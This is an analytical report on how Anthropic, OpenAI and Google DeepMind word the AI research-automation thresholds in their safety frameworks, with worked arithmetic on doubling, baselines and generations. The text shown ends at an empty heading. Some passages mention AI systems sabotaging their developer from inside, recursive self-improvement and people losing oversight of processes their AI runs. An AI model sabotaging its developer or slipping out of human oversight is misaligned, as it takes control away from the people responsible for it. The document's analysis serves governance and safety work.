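# Speed and safety readiness in the AI research-automation thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

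## What is a research-automation threshold, and what can its speed be compared with?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each publishes a policy on the severe harms such models could cause. Each policy contains a research-automation threshold, which is a level of AI-driven automation or acceleration of AI research that calls for stronger precautions. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

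These policies are generally called safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, points at which a model could do something dangerous enough to need new protections. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Companies first adopted frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one that describes their thresholds.

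### Trigger, reason and response

A threshold has three parts. The trigger is the wording that defines when a company has crossed the threshold. The reason explains why crossing it matters, and the response is what the company should then do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the trigger, the reason and the response in one table. A model reaches one of the two research-automation levels when the use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress from historical rates. Google's reason for this level is that anyone who got hold of such a model could move on to more powerful ones, which society might then struggle to adapt to and govern. Google recommends protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would have to copy) at security level 3, a grade from the research institute RAND. It also requires a safety case, a documented argument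 that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use in-house.

Society's ability to govern AI is part of that reason but not part of the trigger. To judge whether Google has reached the level, an assessor needs to know how fast AI is progressing, how fast it progressed in the past, and roughly how much AI contributes to that progress. The state of the safeguards matters afterwards, when Google decides whether it may go ahead.

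OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same division of labour. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches the High level, and for a system that reaches Critical it needs them during development as well. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. In each case, what the company may do next depends partly on its safety readiness, meaning how far the necessary evaluations, safeguards and oversight exist and demonstrably work.

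These parts are easy to confuse. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and adopted more flexible measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old arrangement a "binary trigger", although the promise to stop was a response rather than a trigger.

### Why faster AI research counts as a risk

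AI that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly, as a biological weapon would. The worry is about what follows from it.

Research automation starts with models taking on pieces of research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If this speeds up discovery, the next model reaches any given capability sooner, including dangerous ones. This is why Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats automated research as something that could amplify other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, drew the same link in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

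The speed of AI development can also be compared with the time safety work takes. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and its safety staff need four months to test each one and build safeguards for it, which leaves them two months to spare. If AI help cuts the interval between models to three months and the safety work still takes four, the staff fall a month further behind with every model, and the company must either wait or go ahead with the safety work unfinished.

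Oversight may also weaken, a problem that more time alone would not solve. In a passage of its filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic warns that as its Claude models speed up its work, the company may lose track of some processes, which people could then find hard to understand and control.

The calendar argument assumes that AI will speed up capability research more than safety work, which may not be true. AI also helps with safety work, and if the four months shrank to two, the staff in the example would be ahead again even with a new model every three months. There is some sign of this help. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and that Claude is helping it write secure replacements for outside software. The assumption seems likely to hold for some safety tasks, since watching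 how a model behaves over a month of use takes a month however good the tools are. It is less obvious for others, such as hunting for software flaws.

Anthropic has begun to experiment with giving safety research a head start. For the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research aimed at building more powerful ones, though safety research may use it immediately, The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports.

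### Effective scaling, productivity and progress

Whether research has sped up depends on what is measured. One possible measure is effective scaling, which is growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much performance researchers get from each unit of calculation). The version history of Anthropic's policy records effective scaling as the basis of a threshold that the company separated out in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

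If, in a hypothetical year, a company's training compute grows fourfold and its methods become three times as efficient, effective scaling for the year is 4 × 3 = 12. The new model performs like one that would have needed twelve times the compute under the old methods. Because this growth compounds, doubling its pace fits two such years into one and gives 12 × 12 = 144, not 2 × 12 = 24.

If AI doubles the pace of only the algorithmic work, efficiency rises 3 × 3 = 9 times in the year, compute still grows fourfold, and effective scaling is 9 × 4 = 36. That equals about 1.44 years of growth at the old rate, less than halfway to doubling the overall pace. The company could also reach 144 with no help from AI if efficiency still tripled and it used 48 times the compute, so measuring an acceleration is not enough to tell what caused it.

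People often confuse three other quantities. Researchers' productivity is how much work each person does in a given time. Research output is the code or completed experiments the organisation produces. The rate of capability progress is how quickly its models improve, and it can lag far behind the other two.

The clearest example comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main figures. Employees using the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Meanwhile, scores on the company's benchmark index, which combines results from many standard tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

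Both numbers are uncertain. METR gave the employees' estimates very little weight because they came from quick polls on office chat and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot do much to resolve this uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is too wide to be explained by noise in the index.

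Bottlenecks could be part of the explanation. A reader's comment on an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes the simplest case, in which half of research time goes on coding and the other half on work that coding cannot replace. Even instant coding could then at most double output, and coding ten times faster would raise it to about 1.8 times its previous level, because the thinking and waiting for results would take as long as before. This model is deliberately rigid, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his own assumptions. Output can also rise without more progress. Another commenter describes testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

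The threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 policy could be read as either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. On METR's figures, the company would have passed the productivity threshold several times over if the polls had been taken at face value.

### Human researchers, the past, or safety readiness

A trigger also needs something to compare AI with, and the most direct choice is human researchers. Anthropic and Google each have a trigger that is met if a model could take over the work of research staff at a competitive cost. Assessors can check this by examining a single model, without waiting to see how it affects the company's pace of research.

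Such a trigger may come late, however. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The autumn figures support this objection. Progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled while people still did the research with AI as an assistant, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model when Zinner wrote in November, did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

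The second possible comparison is with a historical baseline, which can be a past rate of progress or a past way of working. This measures how much research has accelerated, whether people or AI do the work, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. METR used Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. AI's contribution also has to be separated from that of extra staff and compute. METR put AI's share of the acceleration at around 80%, but called that number very uncertain.

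Benchmark scores are also a lagging indicator, because a faster trend appears in them only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Forecasts and other leading indicators can give earlier notice, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

A third comparison is with safety readiness, or whether capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards can follow. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from that month to January on roughly this basis. Mathur reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to meet higher safety and security standards first and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Geek, Anthropic is prepared to wait longer if it has not reached the necessary level by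 January.

The argument for comparing speed with safety readiness is that the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on the safeguards around it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The argument against is that readiness has no agreed unit, whereas a benchmark trend is at least a number, even if people dispute what it means. A developer in a hurry would also often be judging its own readiness.

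The comparisons with human researchers and with the past are both called "absolute" here because neither includes a safety quantity. Someone who knew nothing about the state of a company's safeguards could still decide whether its models match its researchers or whether its progress has doubled. Similarly, a police officer can enforce a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or even a ban on driving twice as fast as yesterday, without inspecting the brakes. A rule against driving too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road is relative, because the permitted speed depends on how well the car can stop.

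An absolute trigger can therefore be met while the danger is small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but still found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's threshold. Conversely, an understaffed evaluation team may already be unable to keep up with research that has sped up by only a fifth, and a trigger set at a doubling would give no warning of this.

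### The versions in force

The comparison a developer uses depends on the edition of its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and when Zinner checked the company's policy page in November, the latest dated entry was a risk report from August. The most recent version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1. OpenAI has been revising version 2 of its framework since August 2026. In the names below, R&D stands for research and development.

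| Developer | Safety framework | Version | Date | Name for this risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI R&D |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (under revision) | 15 April 2025 | AI Self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Machine learning R&D (ML R&D) |

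## How does Anthropic word its threshold, and why has it been rewritten?

Anthropic set its first research-automation threshold in October 2024 and has changed the trigger four times since. Most versions compare AI both with human researchers and with a past or expected pace of progress. The human comparison began with one junior researcher and now covers the entire research staff. The speed test has always required a doubling, but Anthropic has revised both what must double and the baseline it is measured against.

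| Version | In force from | Comparison with researchers | Comparison with a pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | One entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March 2025 | The same, as a level called AI R&D-4 | The same, as a level called AI R&D-5 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No separate test | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
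| 3.1 to 3.3 | 2 April 2026 | All research scientists and research engineers | Double the pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same as in 3.1 | Double that pace, and double the fastest sustained pace without such help |

### One junior researcher or a doubled pace

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. In version 2.0, Anthropic reduced self-copying to a checkpoint, a level that prompts more testing but does not itself require stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, which a model could cross in two ways. One was to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The other was to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

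In an appendix, Anthropic explained that it would judge the first half by a model's performance on representative tasks. It would judge the second by growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The acceleration would count as dramatic if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

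Anthropic estimated the average year from three factors. Training compute grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were worth roughly threefold again:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic wrote as "~1000x". The rounding hardly matters, because 1,000-fold growth is still about 1.94 average years' worth. The factor for improvements after training matters more, because it is what Anthropic called an "informal estimate" and squaring magnifies any error in it. If that factor were only two, the average year would come to about 23.5-fold and the threshold to about 550-fold, less than half of 1,225.

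The calculation also could not separate AI's contribution from the effect of heavier spending on chips. The word "cause" in the definition excluded growth from spending alone, but Anthropic did not explain how it would tell the two apart. The measure was based on the world's most capable model, so the growth might also have come from a rival's model.

Anthropic did not have to measure either half of the threshold straight away. It ruled out both if a model could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If Anthropic could not make a convincing case that a model was well below a threshold, it promised to act as though the model had crossed it, which meant stronger precautions.

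Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) turned the two halves into separate levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do the junior researcher's job. AI R&D-5 was dramatic acceleration, and it required tighter security. Version 2.1 kept the 35-fold estimate but dropped the phrase about representative tasks, which had been the definition's only hint of how to judge whether a model could do the job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left both definitions unchanged.

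A model could reach level 5 before level 4, despite the numbering. It might double the pace of progress by making training more efficient, but still not qualify as an entry-level researcher because it is bad at some ordinary part of the job, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

The junior-researcher test, AI R&D-4, was the first to become difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

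### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, explaining in a post that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but staff could not tell whether the models had passed them.

The post gives an example from biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. The junior-researcher test had a similar problem, although the post does not mention it.

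Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the junior researcher from the threshold. The threshold now covered AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic would test only for AI research, and it offered a provisional rule, which it called a "working operationalization". A model would cross the threshold if it "could compress" two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

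The new wording kept the doubling and the baseline years from version 2 but dropped the 35-fold estimate and effective compute, which left "AI progress" without a unit. Because of the word "could", a model would meet the threshold if Anthropic judged it capable of producing the acceleration, even if nobody had observed one.

Anthropic conceded in the same passage that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, although it had just removed one. Part of the old level's purpose may have moved elsewhere in the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the main danger at AI R&D-4 as AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. That threshold is not a direct replacement, because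 it depends on a model's access as well as its skill, but it can apply long before models can do a whole team's research.

Most published criticism of the rewrite concerned Anthropic's promises rather than its definition of the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own published safety roadmap at this threshold.

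*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, who had earlier criticised the company over a leaked draft bill. Calvin said the rewrite was one reason he doubted what Anthropic stood for, because it abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. Those decisions are evidence of what the company is willing to do, but they do not restore a commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

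Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace. This argument concerns the response and does not explain the changes to the threshold that triggers it.

### Doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Readers did object to one ambiguity in the wording, which could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity. Anthropic settled this in April in favour of progress. It presented the revision on its website as a minor clarification, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

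According to the changelog, version 3.1 restored a comparison with human researchers but set it far higher than before. It replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with an estimate of how fast AI would be progressing without significant help from AI. It also required a plausible link between the doubled pace of progress and automation, where version 2 had only used the word "cause".

In a footnote's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scaling is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year of doubled progress gives 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

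On the footnote's numbers, doubling the overall pace of progress can require tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose AI speeds up algorithmic research but cannot provide more chips. Compute still grows threefold, so algorithms have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers might have to become more than three times as productive to achieve this, because some of their extra ideas would have to wait for computers to test them.

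Version 2's figures lead to much the same conclusion. With compute still growing 4.2-fold, better algorithms and improvements after training would together have to supply the remaining 292-fold increase, which is about 2.7 years of their usual combined growth.

The numbers 1,225 and 81 both stand for a doubling, but they assume different growth in a normal year, 35-fold for the first and 9-fold for the second. The 35-fold figure was an estimate, whereas the 9-fold figure is only an illustration. If 35-fold growth is normal, a year of 81-fold growth contains about 1.24 years' worth of progress, well short of the two years' worth that a doubling requires. An assessor could therefore multiply the growth factors correctly and still reach the wrong answer by using the wrong baseline.

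On an index where models normally gain 10 points a year, doubled progress means a gain of 20 points, and no squaring is needed. Anthropic refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index, so both the company and anyone who disputes its result can choose a measure that suits the evidence.

### The whole research staff

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current threshold, which Anthropic can cross in either of two ways. The first is if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

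The new threshold is much harder to meet than the old one. An entry-level researcher works on problems that someone else has chosen, and a more experienced colleague checks the results. A model could take over that job while people still decided which ideas to pursue, how to divide the computing power, and whether a surprising result was a discovery or a bug. To replace the entire staff, models would also have to make those decisions as well as the company's best people do.

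At a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, a model that could do one junior researcher's work would have met the 2024 wording. Models that could replace 990 of the 1,000 would still not meet the first route in the present wording, whether the remaining ten did essential work or just work that is hard to test.

Anthropic's cost limit is also new. If the research staff cost $500 million a year, models that did the same work for $2.5 billion would count, and models that did it for $5 billion would not. Version 2 set no cost limit, so a model that could do a junior researcher's work would have met the definition however expensive it was to run. The new limit excludes work that would be too expensive to repeat. But because computing prices change, the same model could miss the threshold one year and meet it the next without becoming more capable.

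Models could cross the threshold without Anthropic dismissing or reassigning anyone, since the wording concerns what the models would be able to do. They would not have to work faster than people either, so a complete substitute that left the pace of research unchanged would still qualify. In practice they probably would be faster, because a company that could run one AI researcher could run many copies of it.

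The first route would be a poor warning sign on its own because, as METR objected, research could speed up substantially before full automation. The second route can detect that speed-up because it depends on the pace of progress, not on how many people remain.

### When AI only offsets a slowdown

The second route has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
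- The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models, again without significant AI contributions.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before any doubling appears in the data. The company did so in November, basing its declaration on what it expected of future models. The wording does not specify whether the progress that matters is the whole field's or Anthropic's own, and the two can differ for a long time if one company automates its research sooner than its rivals.

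Version 3.4 added the comparison with the fastest past rate, settling a question that version 3.1 had left open. Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is still constant or slowing because something else is holding it back.

For example, suppose the fastest past pace of progress is 1. Chips then become scarce and easy ideas run out, so that without AI the pace would fall to 0.4. If AI makes research 2.5 times as fast, the pace stays at 1 (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). In terms of Anthropic's footnote, effective scaling would fall to about 2.4-fold a year without AI, but with AI it stays at 9-fold.

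Version 3.1 required only double the expected pace of 0.4, which is 0.8, or about 5.8-fold effective scaling. The actual 9-fold growth in this example is well above that. But the same version described the whole route as a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and the example has no acceleration, so the wording supported either answer on whether it met the threshold. Version 3.4 requires a pace of 2, or 81-fold growth, which the example clearly does not meet.

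The table gives this case and four others. Only the two conditions on pace appear in it.

| Hypothetical case | Pace without AI | Multiplied by AI | Actual pace | Against expected pace | Against fastest past pace | Doubled on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | No |
| AI softens a slowdown | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 | No |
| A spending boom with some AI help | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | No |
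| AI doubles a steady pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| The slowdown eases | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Yes |

Each comparison prevents a different mistake. In the spending boom, progress is more than twice as fast as ever before, but most of the increase comes from money. The comparison with the expected pace avoids attributing that increase to AI. In the two slowdowns, AI makes a great difference but progress doesn't speed up, so the comparison with the fastest past pace excludes them from the threshold.

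Anthropic justifies the exclusion by saying the threshold should catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. It argues that if other factors keep offsetting what AI adds, there can be a strong case that the current trend will continue rather than accelerate.

That argument holds only as long as the cancelling continues. The first and last rows have the same multiplier of 2.5, so AI is equally useful in both. The only difference is that chips have become easier to get, or that someone has found new ideas to work on. The pace then doubles, perhaps within months. A company that had waited for the doubling would discover that its research had depended on AI all along. The word "expect" would let Anthropic declare the threshold met as soon as it saw the slowdown ending, but Anthropic would then have to forecast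 chip supply and scientific luck as well as AI.

The exclusion also makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A constant pace is reassuring if the worry is that new capabilities will arrive too quickly, but much less so if the worry is that people will lose track of how their models are developed. In the first row, AI accounts for 60% of the progress, and researchers may understand correspondingly less of it.

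### Why the threshold remains hard to apply

The second route is strictly narrower in version 3.4 than in version 3.1, because Anthropic added a second comparison and tightened the last condition. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but since July this has to seem likely. Anthropic made these changes only a few months before it declared the threshold met, but there is little sign that it did so to escape its policy, since the narrower wording did not prevent the declaration.

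The burden of proof has also shifted. Under version 2, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it doubted that the model was safely below it. Since version 3.1, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that one of the two routes applies. Words such as "expect" and "plausible" mean that the company does not need proof of a doubling or of its cause, but doubt alone is no longer enough because it must conclude that a route applies.

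In the notes on the July revision, Anthropic said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The conditions are hard to apply because no one can observe how fast progress would be without AI once every research team uses it. Anthropic has to estimate that pace, and the result depends on the estimate. Suppose progress runs at 1.8 times the fastest past rate. If Anthropic thinks it would have run at 0.8 times that rate without AI, then AI has more than doubled the pace. If Anthropic thinks the figure would have been 1.2, AI has made progress only 1.5 times as fast.

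The fastest past rate is easier to check because it refers to something that happened. Averaging over three generations also limits the effect of one unusually large advance. If three generations of equal length advanced at rates of 0.8, 1.6 and 0.9, the sustained rate would be 1.1 and the threshold would be double that, 2.2, whereas the middle generation alone would have set it at 3.2. But the period has to come before AI contributed significantly, and researchers have increasingly used AI to write code for years. An early cut-off may leave only slow years in the baseline, which makes a doubling easier to reach, while a late one includes AI-assisted progress and makes it harder.

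Measurement adds further doubt. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, includes results on both sides of a doubling.

The final condition concerns future progress. Two companies could both double their pace of progress and then diverge. At one, AI has taken over all the coding, but the remaining work is slow for reasons AI cannot change, so the pace stays at twice the original. At the other, each new model improves the next by more than the last one did, so the pace rises from 2 to 3 and then 4.5 times the original. Only the second company has the runaway improvement that Anthropic wants to catch, but the two companies' figures are identical in the first year.

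## How does OpenAI word its threshold?

OpenAI has two research-automation levels, High and Critical. It compares AI with a human assistant at High, and with a human scientist or the company's 2024 pace of progress at Critical. In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), self-improvement was part of a broader category, model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and to act for long periods without direction. OpenAI split up that category in April 2025 with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and tracked self-improvement separately because a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse.

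### An engineering assistant for every researcher

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with "those researchers' 2024 baseline".

A model could reach High without being able to do an engineer's whole job. It might be very bad at some tasks but make up for it by doing others in minutes, or by doing many at once. Anthropic's 2024 test required a model to be able to do all of one junior researcher's work, so a very useful model could still fail because it lacked one ordinary skill.

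OpenAI gives no figure for the assistant's impact, which would depend on how each researcher divides their time. If a researcher spends three days a week on engineering and two on choosing experiments and interpreting results, an assistant who is an equally good engineer could double the researcher's output by taking over most of the engineering. If the researcher spends only one day a week on engineering, the same assistant can raise output by at most a quarter, because the other four days' work remains.

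An OpenAI survey allows a rough comparison. *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports what researchers said they would trade to keep their coding agents (AI programs that write and run code by themselves) for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a ten-person team gave up four people, it would be treating the agents as worth four colleagues to the six who remained, or two-thirds of a colleague each. If the agents were worth a full colleague to everyone who stayed, the team could give up five people.

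On that estimate, the agents fall somewhat short of High. The estimate is crude because it treats a mid-career engineer as equal to an average team member, and because people may misjudge how they would manage without tools they use every day.

The High threshold has attracted less criticism than the Critical one. An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that High was "not too high" because models below it were not frightening in this respect.

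### A superhuman scientist or five times the pace

A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI defines this by two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model is "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the "wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives "just 4 weeks" as an example, and the pace must hold "sustainably for several months".

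Wall-clock time is elapsed time, regardless of how many people or chips the company uses. The models in the example, o1 and o3, are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Neither indicator quite matches the phrase "fully automated", because OpenAI could meet either one, and so reach Critical, with people still doing part of the work. Research could run at five times its old pace while people chose the experiments and approved every training run. A superhuman agent might also be so expensive that people continued to do most of the research.

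Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). OpenAI thereby denied full automation but did not address the pace of research. A fivefold pace seems unlikely, though, since by OpenAI's estimate for October, agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

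OpenAI does not define the leading indicator further, so it is unclear whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best one. OpenAI also sets no limit on cost, whereas Anthropic does for models that replace its research staff. The indicator may not give early warning, either. METR's objection to Anthropic, that research could speed up substantially before full automation, applies here too, because large numbers of competent agents might accelerate research before any single agent surpassed a top scientist.

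A fivefold pace is also much further from ordinary research than Anthropic's doubling. In the illustration in Anthropic's footnote, effective scaling is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at double the pace. At five times the pace it would be

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049

If training compute still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 19,683 (59,049 ÷ 3). That is nine normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, compared with three for a doubling.

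### What counts as a generation?

If four weeks is one-fifth of the 2024 time, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI does not state this figure or explain how it chose four weeks. The time from o1 to o3 depends on which public dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

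| Start | End | Interval | One-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 preview | o3 release | 31 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Full o1 release | o3 release | 19 weeks | Just under 4 weeks |
| o1 preview | o3 announcement | 14 weeks | Just under 3 weeks |
| Full o1 release | o3 announcement | 2 weeks | 3 days |

The interval between the two full releases fits best, so OpenAI may have used it. But most of that interval fell in 2025, and the baseline is supposed to be 2024. Release dates reflect safety testing and commercial timing as well as research.

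The time it takes to build a model can differ from the time between releases. If five teams each needed 20 weeks to build a generation and started four weeks apart, a new generation would arrive every four weeks, although none took less time to build than before. OpenAI's wording seems to refer to the time each improvement takes, which would exclude this case, but a company that tracked only its releases would see a fivefold acceleration.

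Frequent releases make generations harder to count. OpenAI said in version 2 that it could now deploy "better models more often than ever". Its *Safety* news page listed documents on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026, on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and on GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI would already have beaten the four-week pace that autumn if every named model counted as a generation. But if only a new whole number counted, a company could make enormous progress through decimal updates without ever completing a generation.

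The words "equivalent progress" should prevent both mistakes, since they make the size of the improvement matter rather than the name. But OpenAI does not specify how to measure the step from o1 to o3, and test scores are an awkward unit. If one model scores 40% on a test and the next scores 70%, there is room for only one more 30-point gain. Assessors would then have to switch to a harder test and decide how many points on it equal 30 on the old one.

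OpenAI has since suggested perplexity as a unit for a related purpose. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes its 30 November proposal for industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

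Perplexity would be easier to compare between companies than "generations", provided they used the same text and split it into pieces the same way. But it may be a poor measure of the step OpenAI chose as its example. OpenAI explained in the document released with o3 that it trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful reasoning. That can make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

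### How long is "several months"?

The lagging indicator requires the fivefold pace to last, so one lucky discovery would not trigger a halt in development. But the longer OpenAI waits to see whether the pace lasts, the more progress it makes.

| Meaning of "several months" | Generations at four weeks each | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 3 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 30 months |
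| 9 months | Nearly 10 | 45 months |

If the faster pace had to last six months, OpenAI would have made six improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3, and be halfway through a seventh, before the indicator was met.

If "sustainably" means that the pace looks likely to last, OpenAI might declare the level reached after the first four-week generation. But the label "lagging indicator" suggests that it would wait for the months to pass. It is also unclear whether an interruption restarts the count. If five generations took 4, 4, 7, 4 and 4 weeks, four of them would meet the test, but the average would be 4.6 weeks, which is slightly too slow.

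### A baseline that stays in 2024

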